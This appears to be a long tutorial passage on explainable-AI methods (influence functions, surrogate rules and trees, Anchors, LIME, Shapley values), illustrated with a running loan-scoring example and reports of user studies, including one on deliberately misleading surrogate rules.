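Someone who knows the model can choose examples as a teacher would. If incomes and debts are in whole thousands, every score is a whole number, and two applicants can teach the cut-off to a reader who knows the formula. Both could have a debt of 13 and no missed payments, with incomes of 45 and 46. The bank refuses the first, who scores 19, and approves the second, who scores 20. But a reader who doesn't know the formula might conclude from the same pair that the bank requires an income of 46, although it approved applicant 8 with an income of 30. So good teaching examples depend on what the learner already believes.

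An approach called Bayesian Teaching makes this dependence explicit by simulating the learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used it to explain an image classifier. Their program favoured sets of training images that made a simulated learner likely to give the classifier's answer:

probability of choosing a set of examples ∝ probability that the learner gives the model's answer after seeing the set

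Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the classifier had chosen. The full explanation consisted of two example images for each label and maps of the pixels that mattered. It raised the share of correct predictions from 49.8% among 76 people without explanations to 55.0% among 66 people with them.

Most of the benefit came from cases where the classifier was wrong. People without explanations tended to assume that it would give the same answer they would, so they predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. With explanations, they predicted 79% and 44%. The experiment contained twice as many mistakes as correct answers, which made the overall benefit look larger. With equal numbers, the same rates would mean that people predicted 58.9% of answers correctly without explanations and 61.4% with them.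 The maps may also account for some of the improvement.

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that every explanation method relies on a model of the learner, even if that model is unstated. A developer who gives readers a random sample of predictions assumes that they will correctly infer the rest.

### What readers infer from similar cases

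Readers usually fill those gaps by looking for the example most like the new case. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that prototypes suit this habit and deserve more use with tabular data. Doctors, for instance, compare patients with "illness scripts", their mental prototypes of how a disease usually presents. Some experimental results support the use of prototypes, including the gain from them in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people predicting the decisions of a program that drove a simulated racing car. Prototypes helped people predict the program's failures, though the people who saw them didn't report more confidence overall.

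Similarity is a poor guide where a small change in the input greatly changes the output. Applicant 9 has an income of 55, a debt of 11 and two missed payments, and scores 3. Someone with the same income and missed payments but a debt of 10 would score 35. A reader who relied on applicant 9 as the closest example would predict a refusal for this person, but the bank would approve the loan. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier evidence that cases near the boundary between two outcomes are often more informative than the nearest cases.

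Readers must also be able to see what makes two cases similar. They can compare two photographs at a glance, but two hundred-entry patient records will agree on some entries and differ on many. A doctor who learns only that the model treats the patients alike has to guess which entries matter. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection* notes that prototypes tend to require knowledge of the subject. A typical record may therefore mean little to a layperson.

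*Comparables XAI* (2026) describes explanations by example as accessible but imprecise, and takes a remedy from property valuation. A valuer starts from the price of a similar home and adjusts it for each difference. The bank could explain Ana's score by starting from applicant 3, who scores 41 and has the same debt and missed payments. Ana's income is 30 lower, which brings the score down to 11. Adjustments get harder when features interact. Applicant 5 scores 34 and has Ana's income, but a debt of 8 and two missed payments. If we raise the debt to 12 first, the score falls by 38, and removing a missed payment then adds 15. If we remove the missed payment first, the score doesn't change, and raising the debt then lowers it by 23. Both orders end at 11, but the adjustment for debt depends on which order we use.

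A few examples can also look like the whole basis of a decision when they are only part of it. ProtoPool is an image classifier that compares each image with learned prototypes, so the prototypes are part of how it decides. But HackerNoon's *Human Understanding of AI Decisions* reports that when testers kept only the ten most active of its 202 prototypes, just 12% of its decisions on a set of bird photographs stayed the same. With 100 prototypes, 39% did. Yet *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 survey, found that examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including its wrong ones.

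### Which training examples shaped a prediction?

Example predictions show what a finished model does, while influential training examples show where that behaviour came from. If the bank had trained its model on past borrowers, one group of defaults might explain why the model penalises missed payments. Knowing about those borrowers would help an engineer who suspected faulty records, but it wouldn't help Ana predict whom the bank will approve.

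The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. This is far too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics that needs no retraining. Training minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a training example *z* and a test input *t*, the estimate is:

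change in loss on *t* if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

*n* is the number of training examples. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on one example would change with each parameter, and the Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. The product *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*) estimates how far the parameters would move without *z*, and *g*(*t*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on *t*. A positive result means that *z* helped with *t*, because the loss on *t* would rise without *z*.

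A model with one parameter shows how the estimate works. Suppose it predicts the same debt for everyone, and training on the ten applicants sets this prediction to their average, 10.9. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for applicant 7, whose debt is 20, is 2 × (10.9 − 20) = −18.2, and the curvature is 2. The estimated effect of removing applicant 7 is therefore (1/10) × (−18.2 / 2) = −0.91. The average of the other nine debts is 9.89, so the true change is −1.01. The estimate would be closer to the true change with more data, since each example would then affect the average less.

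Koh and Liang used the method to find the source of a model's errors. They took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 young children, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a model on 127 features to predict which patients would return, and it misclassified many children. The weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

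The training examples that influence a prediction don't have to resemble the case being predicted. When Koh and Liang trained a neural network to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. A reader who assumed that influential images resembled the fish would misunderstand the model.

### Why influence estimates can fail in deep networks

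Koh and Liang's estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining for a small network of about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network but 0.22 for one with 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

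The estimate assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The estimate also approximates the loss as a bowl around the current parameters, and Basu and colleagues found that this approximation gets worse as networks get deeper. *H* has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

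Retraining is an unreliable standard too. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the full data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily obscure the effect of removing one photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, conclude that influence function estimates predict fairly accurately how the current model would change if it had to fit *z* less well while keeping its other predictions close to what they are now. This is enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show whether a model trained from scratch without *z* would have given a different answer, which is what people usually want to know.

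### Influence in language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models, but until recently they rarely checked whether the "influential" texts contained what the model needed to learn. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the data, and the other saw none of the sentences with a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence estimates ranked the sentences withheld from the second model highly.

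The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30% in the model trained on the most text, while a keyword search scored 100%. The influence methods did better on these pronouns in models trained on less text. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the top-ranked sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France.

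These low figures don't prove that the estimates were wrong. Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered the accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia by only 3.2 percentage points, so the model may have learned a lot from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence estimates to look for such evidence about grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential of the remaining sentences harmed the model more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, which few people who receive an explanation could afford.

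Different methods of estimating influence can also identify different texts as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they already want to make about the data.

A newer method, MAGIC, follows the effect of each piece of data through the actual steps of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on small language models learning arithmetic. They removed sets of training data, retrained, and measured how well MAGIC had predicted the order of the resulting losses. The correlation was about 0.2, close to chance, over a full training run, but between 0.86 and 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps each.

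Even these accurate rankings applied only to a single training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point or the training settings, the rankings of the same blocks of text had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.09 at most). But worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented across runs among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably accounts for part of the difference. For language models, the evidence is therefore better for statements such as "the model learned this from worked examples" than for claims about which particular document is behind an answer.

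## Can a few rules or a small tree stand in for the model?

Readers of example predictions have to find the pattern themselves, and they may find the wrong one. A developer can instead fit a surrogate, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and give readers a pattern that someone has already compared with the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, which may be real records, invented ones or both.
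2. Run the model on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a small tree or rule list to these outputs.
4. Compare the surrogate with the model on further inputs and count how often they agree.

The share of inputs on which they agree is the surrogate's fidelity.

Suppose someone who can't see the loan formula tries to summarise the ten decisions in the table. They start with one rule and add others to fix its errors:

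| Rule | Decisions matched so far | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the debt is above 10 and a payment was missed, otherwise approve | 8 of 10 | Applicants 3 and 4 |
| Before that, approve anyone with an income of 75 or more | 9 of 10 | Applicant 4 |
| Also refuse if the debt is above 10 and the income is below 45 | 10 of 10 | None |

The finished list has perfect fidelity on the ten applicants, but it can disagree with the bank's model on other people. Someone with an income of 20, a debt of 5 and no missed payments scores 10, so the model refuses them, but the list approves them. None of the ten has both a small debt and an income that low, so the list could match the model on all of them without a rule that refuses such people.

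For a broader test, we can combine four incomes (20, 40, 60 and 80) with three debts (5, 15 and 25) and either no missed payments or one. The list agrees with the model on 20 of these 24 applications, a fidelity of 83%. The model would refuse all four of the loans that the list gets wrong. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs were used to measure it.

### Trepan

Trepan, an early program for fitting surrogates, builds a decision tree from a neural network without using the network's weights or internal structure. Craven and Shavlik described it in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* in the mid-1990s.

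Ordinary tree-building programs split their training examples at every question, so the questions near the bottom of the tree are based on only a few examples. Trepan avoids this by generating more examples and using the network to label them. For a branch that contains only patients over 60 with high blood pressure, it generates more such patients until it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the next question. It draws each feature's value separately, from the values in the training data that fit the branch.

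Trepan also decides where the tree should grow next:

priority of a branch = share of inputs that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

A branch that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them has a priority of 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them has a priority of 0.05, so Trepan extends that one first. Trepan stops at a limit the user sets, because a tree may have to be very large to describe a network with high fidelity. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 questions, some of them compound, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

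They compared Trepan's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

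Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on gene promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

The fidelity figures are harder to judge, because two accurate classifiers agree on most cases even if neither imitates the other. On protein-coding DNA, the network was right 94.1% of the time and C4.5's tree 90.3%, so they must have agreed on at least 84.4% of cases. Trepan's tree agreed with the network on 92.4%, which is above that minimum, but Craven and Shavlik did not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks. They also measured how understandable the trees were by counting questions and symbols, without testing any readers.

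### Customisable decision sets

A rule in an ordered list can be misleading on its own. "Refuse if the debt is above 10 and a payment was missed" is the second rule in the loan list, and it applies only to people whom the first rule hasn't already approved. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, avoid this with decision sets, in which the order of the rules doesn't matter. Their program, MUSE, arranges the rules in two levels. The outer level picks out a group of people, and the inner level describes how the model treats that group. The loan list would become:

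- If the debt is 10 or less, approve.
- If the debt is above 10:
  - refuse if the income is below 45
  - refuse if a payment was missed and the income is below 75
  - otherwise approve.

MUSE searches a large pool of candidate rules for a set that agrees with the model and covers as many cases as possible. It penalises sets with many conditions, overlapping rules, or the same feature at both levels. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules and five groups. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, but the search is guaranteed to find one that scores at least about a fifth as high as the best. Users can also choose the features for the outer level, so a doctor could ask how a model treats patients who smoke and don't exercise.

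The main test used a neural network that predicted depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) had reported a fidelity of about 85% for an earlier version of the method.

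Thirty-three people then answered questions such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classified as healthy. Those with MUSE's rules answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds per question. Those with rules from one older method answered 89.2% correctly in 231 seconds, and those with rules from another answered 83.7% correctly in 369 seconds. Another 11 people, given rules customised to each question, answered 98.3% correctly in 78 seconds.

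These results suggest that the rules are easy to understand, but the researchers marked the answers against the rules, not the network. If the rules have a fidelity of 80%, a reader who understands them perfectly will still be wrong about the network's prediction for one patient in five.

### Anchors

One way to make rules more reliable is to have them cover fewer cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a single prediction with a rule that is nearly always right where it applies and makes no claim about other inputs. For example, a review containing the words "not" and "bad" might almost always get the prediction "positive", whatever its other words are. The method alters the original input many times and measures two quantities:

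precision = share of the altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original prediction

coverage = share of all the altered inputs that satisfy the rule

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is very likely to be at least 95%. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each stage. It tests a candidate on more altered inputs when its precision is still in doubt. It then picks the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

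We can try this on Ana's refusal, using the 24 applications as the altered inputs. Suppose the rule is that the model refuses anyone with a debt above 10 and a missed payment. Eight applications meet those conditions and the model refuses seven of them, so coverage is 33% and precision is 87.5%, which is too low. If we add the condition that income is below 75, six applications remain and the model refuses them all, which raises precision to 100% and lowers coverage to 25%. But the new rule also applies to Ana with an income of 60, and the model would approve her with a score of 21. The rule had 100% precision only because none of the 24 applications was close enough to the cut-off.

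Anchors can reveal strange behaviour that a summary of the whole model might miss. One program answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "what". The program also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture showed.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had studied machine learning. The students saw ten predictions, then explanations of one and later two of them. At each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases and could reply "I don't know". These are the results before any explanation and after the first one:

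| Task | Explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income | Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Reoffending | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Reoffending | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| Reoffending | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |

Students with anchors were fast and almost never wrong, but they left most cases unanswered. Multiplying the two percentages for the income task shows that they predicted about 43% of all cases correctly, compared with 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. Hase and Bansal, who made everyone answer every question, found no clear benefit from anchors. Anchors therefore seem most useful to people who are free to say "I don't know", such as an auditor who can run the model on any case the rule doesn't cover.

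Predictions close to a model's cut-off are hard to anchor. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve recorded attributes, including his race, age range and occupation. A rule this long shows that almost any change could flip the prediction, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

### Accurate rules that mislead

A surrogate can almost always agree with the model and still give a false impression of how the model works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to build such surrogates and test whether people would believe them. They surveyed 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, about which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant is a risk. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and they unanimously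 rejected race and gender.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also fitted three sets of rules to it, each with different restrictions on the features it could mention. Of the students, 41 went on to the main test. Each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

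| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First set of rules | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second set of rules | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third set of rules | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are far too large to be chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, did not prevent the effect.

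Such rules are possible because features often carry the same information. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the data. A model that approves when *x*₂ is at least 0 and a surrogate that approves when *x*₁ is at least 0 will always agree on that data, although they share no features. Similarly, a surrogate can leave out race if a combination of other features can largely replace it, even if no single feature matches it.

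The bank could do something similar with the earlier rule, "approve anyone with a debt of 10 or less, or an income of 70 or more", which matched all ten decisions without using missed payments. This rule also matches the model on 20 of the 24 further applications, as many as the longer list does. A bank that wanted to hide its penalty for missed payments could publish the rule and truthfully report its fidelity.

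The experiment doesn't show how often surrogates mislead people in practice, since Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately kept race and gender out of two of them. But a program that optimizes only for high fidelity and short rules may not pick the features the model uses, so it could produce a misleading surrogate by accident. Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of post-hoc explanation, argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead.

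One possible defence is to let people ask for other views of the model. When six more law students could explore MUSE's rules for groups they chose, such as defendants of different races, only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well this defence works.

### Testing on changed inputs

Another defence is to test surrogates on changed inputs as well as typical ones. If we alter *x*₂ and leave *x*₁ alone, the model's decision may change but the surrogate's will not, which exposes the difference. In the loan example, we can replace one of Ana's features at a time with the typical applicant's value:

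| Change to Ana's application | Model | Longer list | Rule without missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 60 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debt of 10 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| No missed payments | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The two surrogates had the same fidelity on both earlier sets of applications, but here the longer list is right twice and the other only once.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, build this kind of test into the fitting. Let *B* be the model, *E* the surrogate and *δ* a change to the input. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate that minimises

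average over inputs *x* of [ the largest error between *E*(*x* + *δ*) and *B*(*x* + *δ*) ]

where the largest error is over all allowed changes, typically small changes to a few features. For models with numerical outputs, they prove that if this average is at most *ε*, the surrogate also responds to a change in any one feature much as the model does. On average, the two responses differ by at most 2*ε*.

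They tested ROPE on records of defendants, students and patients. Each dataset covered two places, such as two states, so they fitted the surrogates in one place and measured fidelity in both:

| Method | Defendants | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
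| ROPE, several sets of rules | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

MUSE lost the most fidelity in the new place, probably because it learns only from the original data. LIME, which also uses altered inputs, lost somewhat less. A single set of ROPE's rules fitted the original data less well than MUSE but lost much less fidelity in the new place. With several sets, each for a different group of people, ROPE fitted the original data at least as well as MUSE.

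ROPE also recovered more of the rules a model used. When the model for defendants was a set of rules, ROPE's single set contained 6.2 of those rules on average and MUSE's contained 4.4. This is better evidence than fidelity alone that a surrogate isn't misleading, because it compares the rules themselves.

Testers still have to decide which changes to allow, and a surrogate can be wrong about any change they leave out. If the changes are large, a surrogate may also use its few rules to match the model's arbitrary outputs for inputs that will never occur.

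### How large does the tree have to be?

A surrogate can also have low fidelity because it is too small. Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a fixed value, but the bank compares income with debt. An applicant with no debt needs an income of 20, one with a debt of 1 needs 22, and so on up to 40 for a debt of 10. A tree that matches the model exactly needs a separate income threshold for each of these eleven debts, and more for larger ones, while the formula covers them all in one line.

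*ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees and the models they imitate. As trees imitating a whole model were allowed to grow deeper, their number of leaves, or endpoints, grew exponentially, while fidelity rose and then levelled off. Trees for the neighbourhood of a single input stayed much smaller and still had high fidelity.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a rough formula for such local trees. If the model's output doesn't change too abruptly, the error of the best tree is at most proportional to

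2^(−*d*/*k*)

where *d* is the depth of the tree and *k* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary nearby. Halving this limit on the error takes *k* more levels, and each level can double the number of leaves. With *k* = 3, the tree may need eight times as many leaves, and with *k* = 10 it may need 1,024 times as many. A particular model might need far fewer, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

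*The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) proves that for some functions, a tree needs a minimum number of leaves to get its error below a given level. A simple example is the function that checks whether an odd number of yes-or-no features are "yes". Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a tree has to test every feature on every path. With 20 features, it needs 2²⁰ leaves, or over a million.

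Bressan (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asks when a small tree can approximate a yes-or-no classification, given a stock of simple questions. Exactly one of three things is true:

- Trees built from these questions cannot get arbitrarily close to the classification.
- They can get arbitrarily close, but no general rule limits the depth needed for a given accuracy.
- Some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution of the data.

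Even a weak general guarantee about depth therefore implies that some fixed depth always suffices. That depth may still be far too great for a reader to follow, and a developer who has only a black box usually won't know which of the three cases applies.

### Programs as summaries

A program can be much shorter than a tree because it can calculate. "Count the yes answers and check whether the total is odd" replaces the tree with a million leaves. The bank's own formula is the shortest complete summary of the loan model. But a short program can misdescribe a network's mechanism even if its outputs always match the network's.

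Two different programs can reproduce the loan model exactly. The first counts missed payments only if the debt is above 10, stores that count, and then subtracts 15 points for each missed payment counted. The second stores the total number of missed payments and checks the debt only when it subtracts the points. Their outputs are identical, so comparing outputs can't show which program better describes the two-neuron loan network.

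An interchange intervention can tell the two programs apart. It takes an internal value from a model's run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. For applicant 5, who has two missed payments and a small debt, neuron B is 0. Inserting this 0 into Ana's run raises her score to 26, and the network approves the loan. Swapping the stored number in the first program has the same effect. In the second program, the stored number for applicant 5 is 2, so the swap lowers Ana's score to 50 − 24 − 30 = −4. Neuron B therefore corresponds to the first program's count, not the second's.

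*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends such tests for sparse autoencoders and the other stand-ins that researchers now build for large networks, including language models. The survey warns that these stand-ins may contain features and mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. Researchers can also train more faithful stand-ins by rewarding them for responding to interchange interventions as the original does.

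Stand-ins for the inside of a network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, much as MUSE's rules did in a new state. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) replaced parts of trained networks with simplified versions. The simplified networks behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but less so on new kinds, such as code in programming languages missing from the training data. They often did worse than the originals on the new data, so a researcher who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

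The error could be serious for a safety team that looks in a stand-in for a mechanism that produces deception. Even if the team finds none, the original model may still have one that is responsible for behaviour the stand-in fails to reproduce.

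## What does a list of the most important features say?

A surrogate tree shows how features combine to produce a prediction. A feature attribution is simpler because it gives each feature a single importance score. But "important" has several meanings, and the ranking of the features can change depending on which one is used.

Lakkaraju and colleagues separate two meanings of "important". The output may be sensitive to the feature, so that a small change in the feature changes the output a lot, or the feature may have contributed a large part of this particular output. A third meaning is that the feature is necessary for the prediction, because changing that feature alone could lead to a different prediction. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) defines this third meaning formally for sets of features.

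Applicant 6 has an income of 45, a debt of 14 and one missed payment, and scores 2. The score is most sensitive to missed payments, since each one subtracts 15 points, while a unit of debt subtracts 2 and a unit of income adds 1. But without the missed payment, the applicant would score 17 and the bank would still refuse. A large enough increase in income or reduction in debt would reverse the refusal on its own. The score is least sensitive to income, yet income accounts for 15 points of the shortfall because it is 15 below the typical applicant's.

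### How LIME works

LIME fits a small linear model around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some of the parts removed. In a photograph, LIME greys out the removed patches.
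3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Choose a few parts and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The fit minimises

sum over copies *z* of *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f* is the model, *g* is the weighted sum and *π*(*z*) is the closeness weight. The user sets how many parts *g* may contain and how quickly *π* falls with distance. For tabular data, LIME can add random noise to the features instead of removing them.

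The second setting can change the answer considerably. Suppose we keep Ana's income and missed payment fixed, vary only her debt and weight every copy equally. With debts of 11, 12 and 13, the scores are 13, 11 and 9, so the fitted weight for debt is −2. With debts from 9 to 15, the fit also includes the drop of 17 points between debts of 10 and 11, and the weight becomes −4.7. The weight of −2 is right for small changes to Ana's debt, but −4.7 is an average that doesn't match any single step in the range.

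Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features mattered. On average, LIME found over 90% of these features. They also acknowledge that a linear fit may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear near the input, and that the parts of the input chosen for the explanation may be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture can explain the label.

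### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice a faulty model. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

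| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A second look may account for some of the improvement, as in Hase and Bansal's study, but probably not most of it, because the explanations pointed directly at the snow. The question was also easy to answer with this kind of explanation, since the students only had to notice that the background mattered, not work out how much it mattered or what the model would do with a different picture.

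LIME exposed a similar fault in a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model was 94% accurate on held-out messages but relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Online workers with no training in machine learning used LIME's lists to choose words to delete. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, the models did much better on ordinary web pages about religion.

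### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

The calculation needs a baseline, an input to compare with. For Ana, we can start with the typical applicant, who scores 40, and change the features to Ana's values one at a time until we reach her score of 11. We record how much the score moves at each step, repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average the results. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

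*φᵢ* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

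Three features can come in six orders, but for Ana all that matters is whether her debt or her missed payment comes first:

| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before missed payment (3 orders) | −10 | −4 | −15 |
| Missed payment before debt (3 orders) | −10 | −19 | 0 |
| Average, the Shapley value | −10 | −11.5 | −7.5 |

The three Shapley values add up to −29, which is exactly how far Ana falls short of the typical applicant.

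Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference being explained, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The scores are unique only once someone has defined the model's output when a feature is "missing". Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have over a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with closeness weights derived from the Shapley formula.

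### What the split hides

Shapley's formula splits the 15-point penalty equally between debt and the missed payment, so the −11.5 for debt combines a 4-point deduction for the debt itself with 7.5 points from the penalty. This is a reasonable way to divide the points, but no change to Ana's missed payment would move her score by 7.5 points. Removing it raises her score by 15, and adding a missed payment to the typical applicant's record leaves that applicant's score unchanged.

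The scores don't show whether there was any interaction at all. Suppose another bank uses this model:

score = 37.5 + income − 5.75 × debt − 7.5 × missed payments

The second bank's model also gives Ana a score of 11 and the typical applicant a score of 40, and Ana's Shapley values are again −10, −11.5 and −7.5. But if she had no missed payment, she would score 18.5 with this model and 26 with the first bank's. With a cut-off of 20, the second bank would still refuse her and the first would give her the loan. Someone who has only her Shapley values can't tell whether having no missed payment would get her the loan.

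### The choice of baseline

Ana's values also depend on whom we compare her with:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 40 | −10 | −11.5 | −7.5 | −29 |
| Applicant 3 | 41 | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Applicant 5 | 34 | 0 | −30.5 | +7.5 | −23 |

Applicant 3 has the same debt and missed payments as Ana, so income accounts for the entire difference between them. Applicant 5 missed two payments, so Ana's single missed payment counts in her favour. All three rows are correct answers to different questions, and "income was the most important feature" is true only in the second row.

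SHAP usually compares an input with a sample of the training data, which amounts to averaging over many baselines. The average still depends on which examples are in the sample. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose this reference group to fit a contrastive question of the kind Miller describes, rather than treat it as a technical setting.

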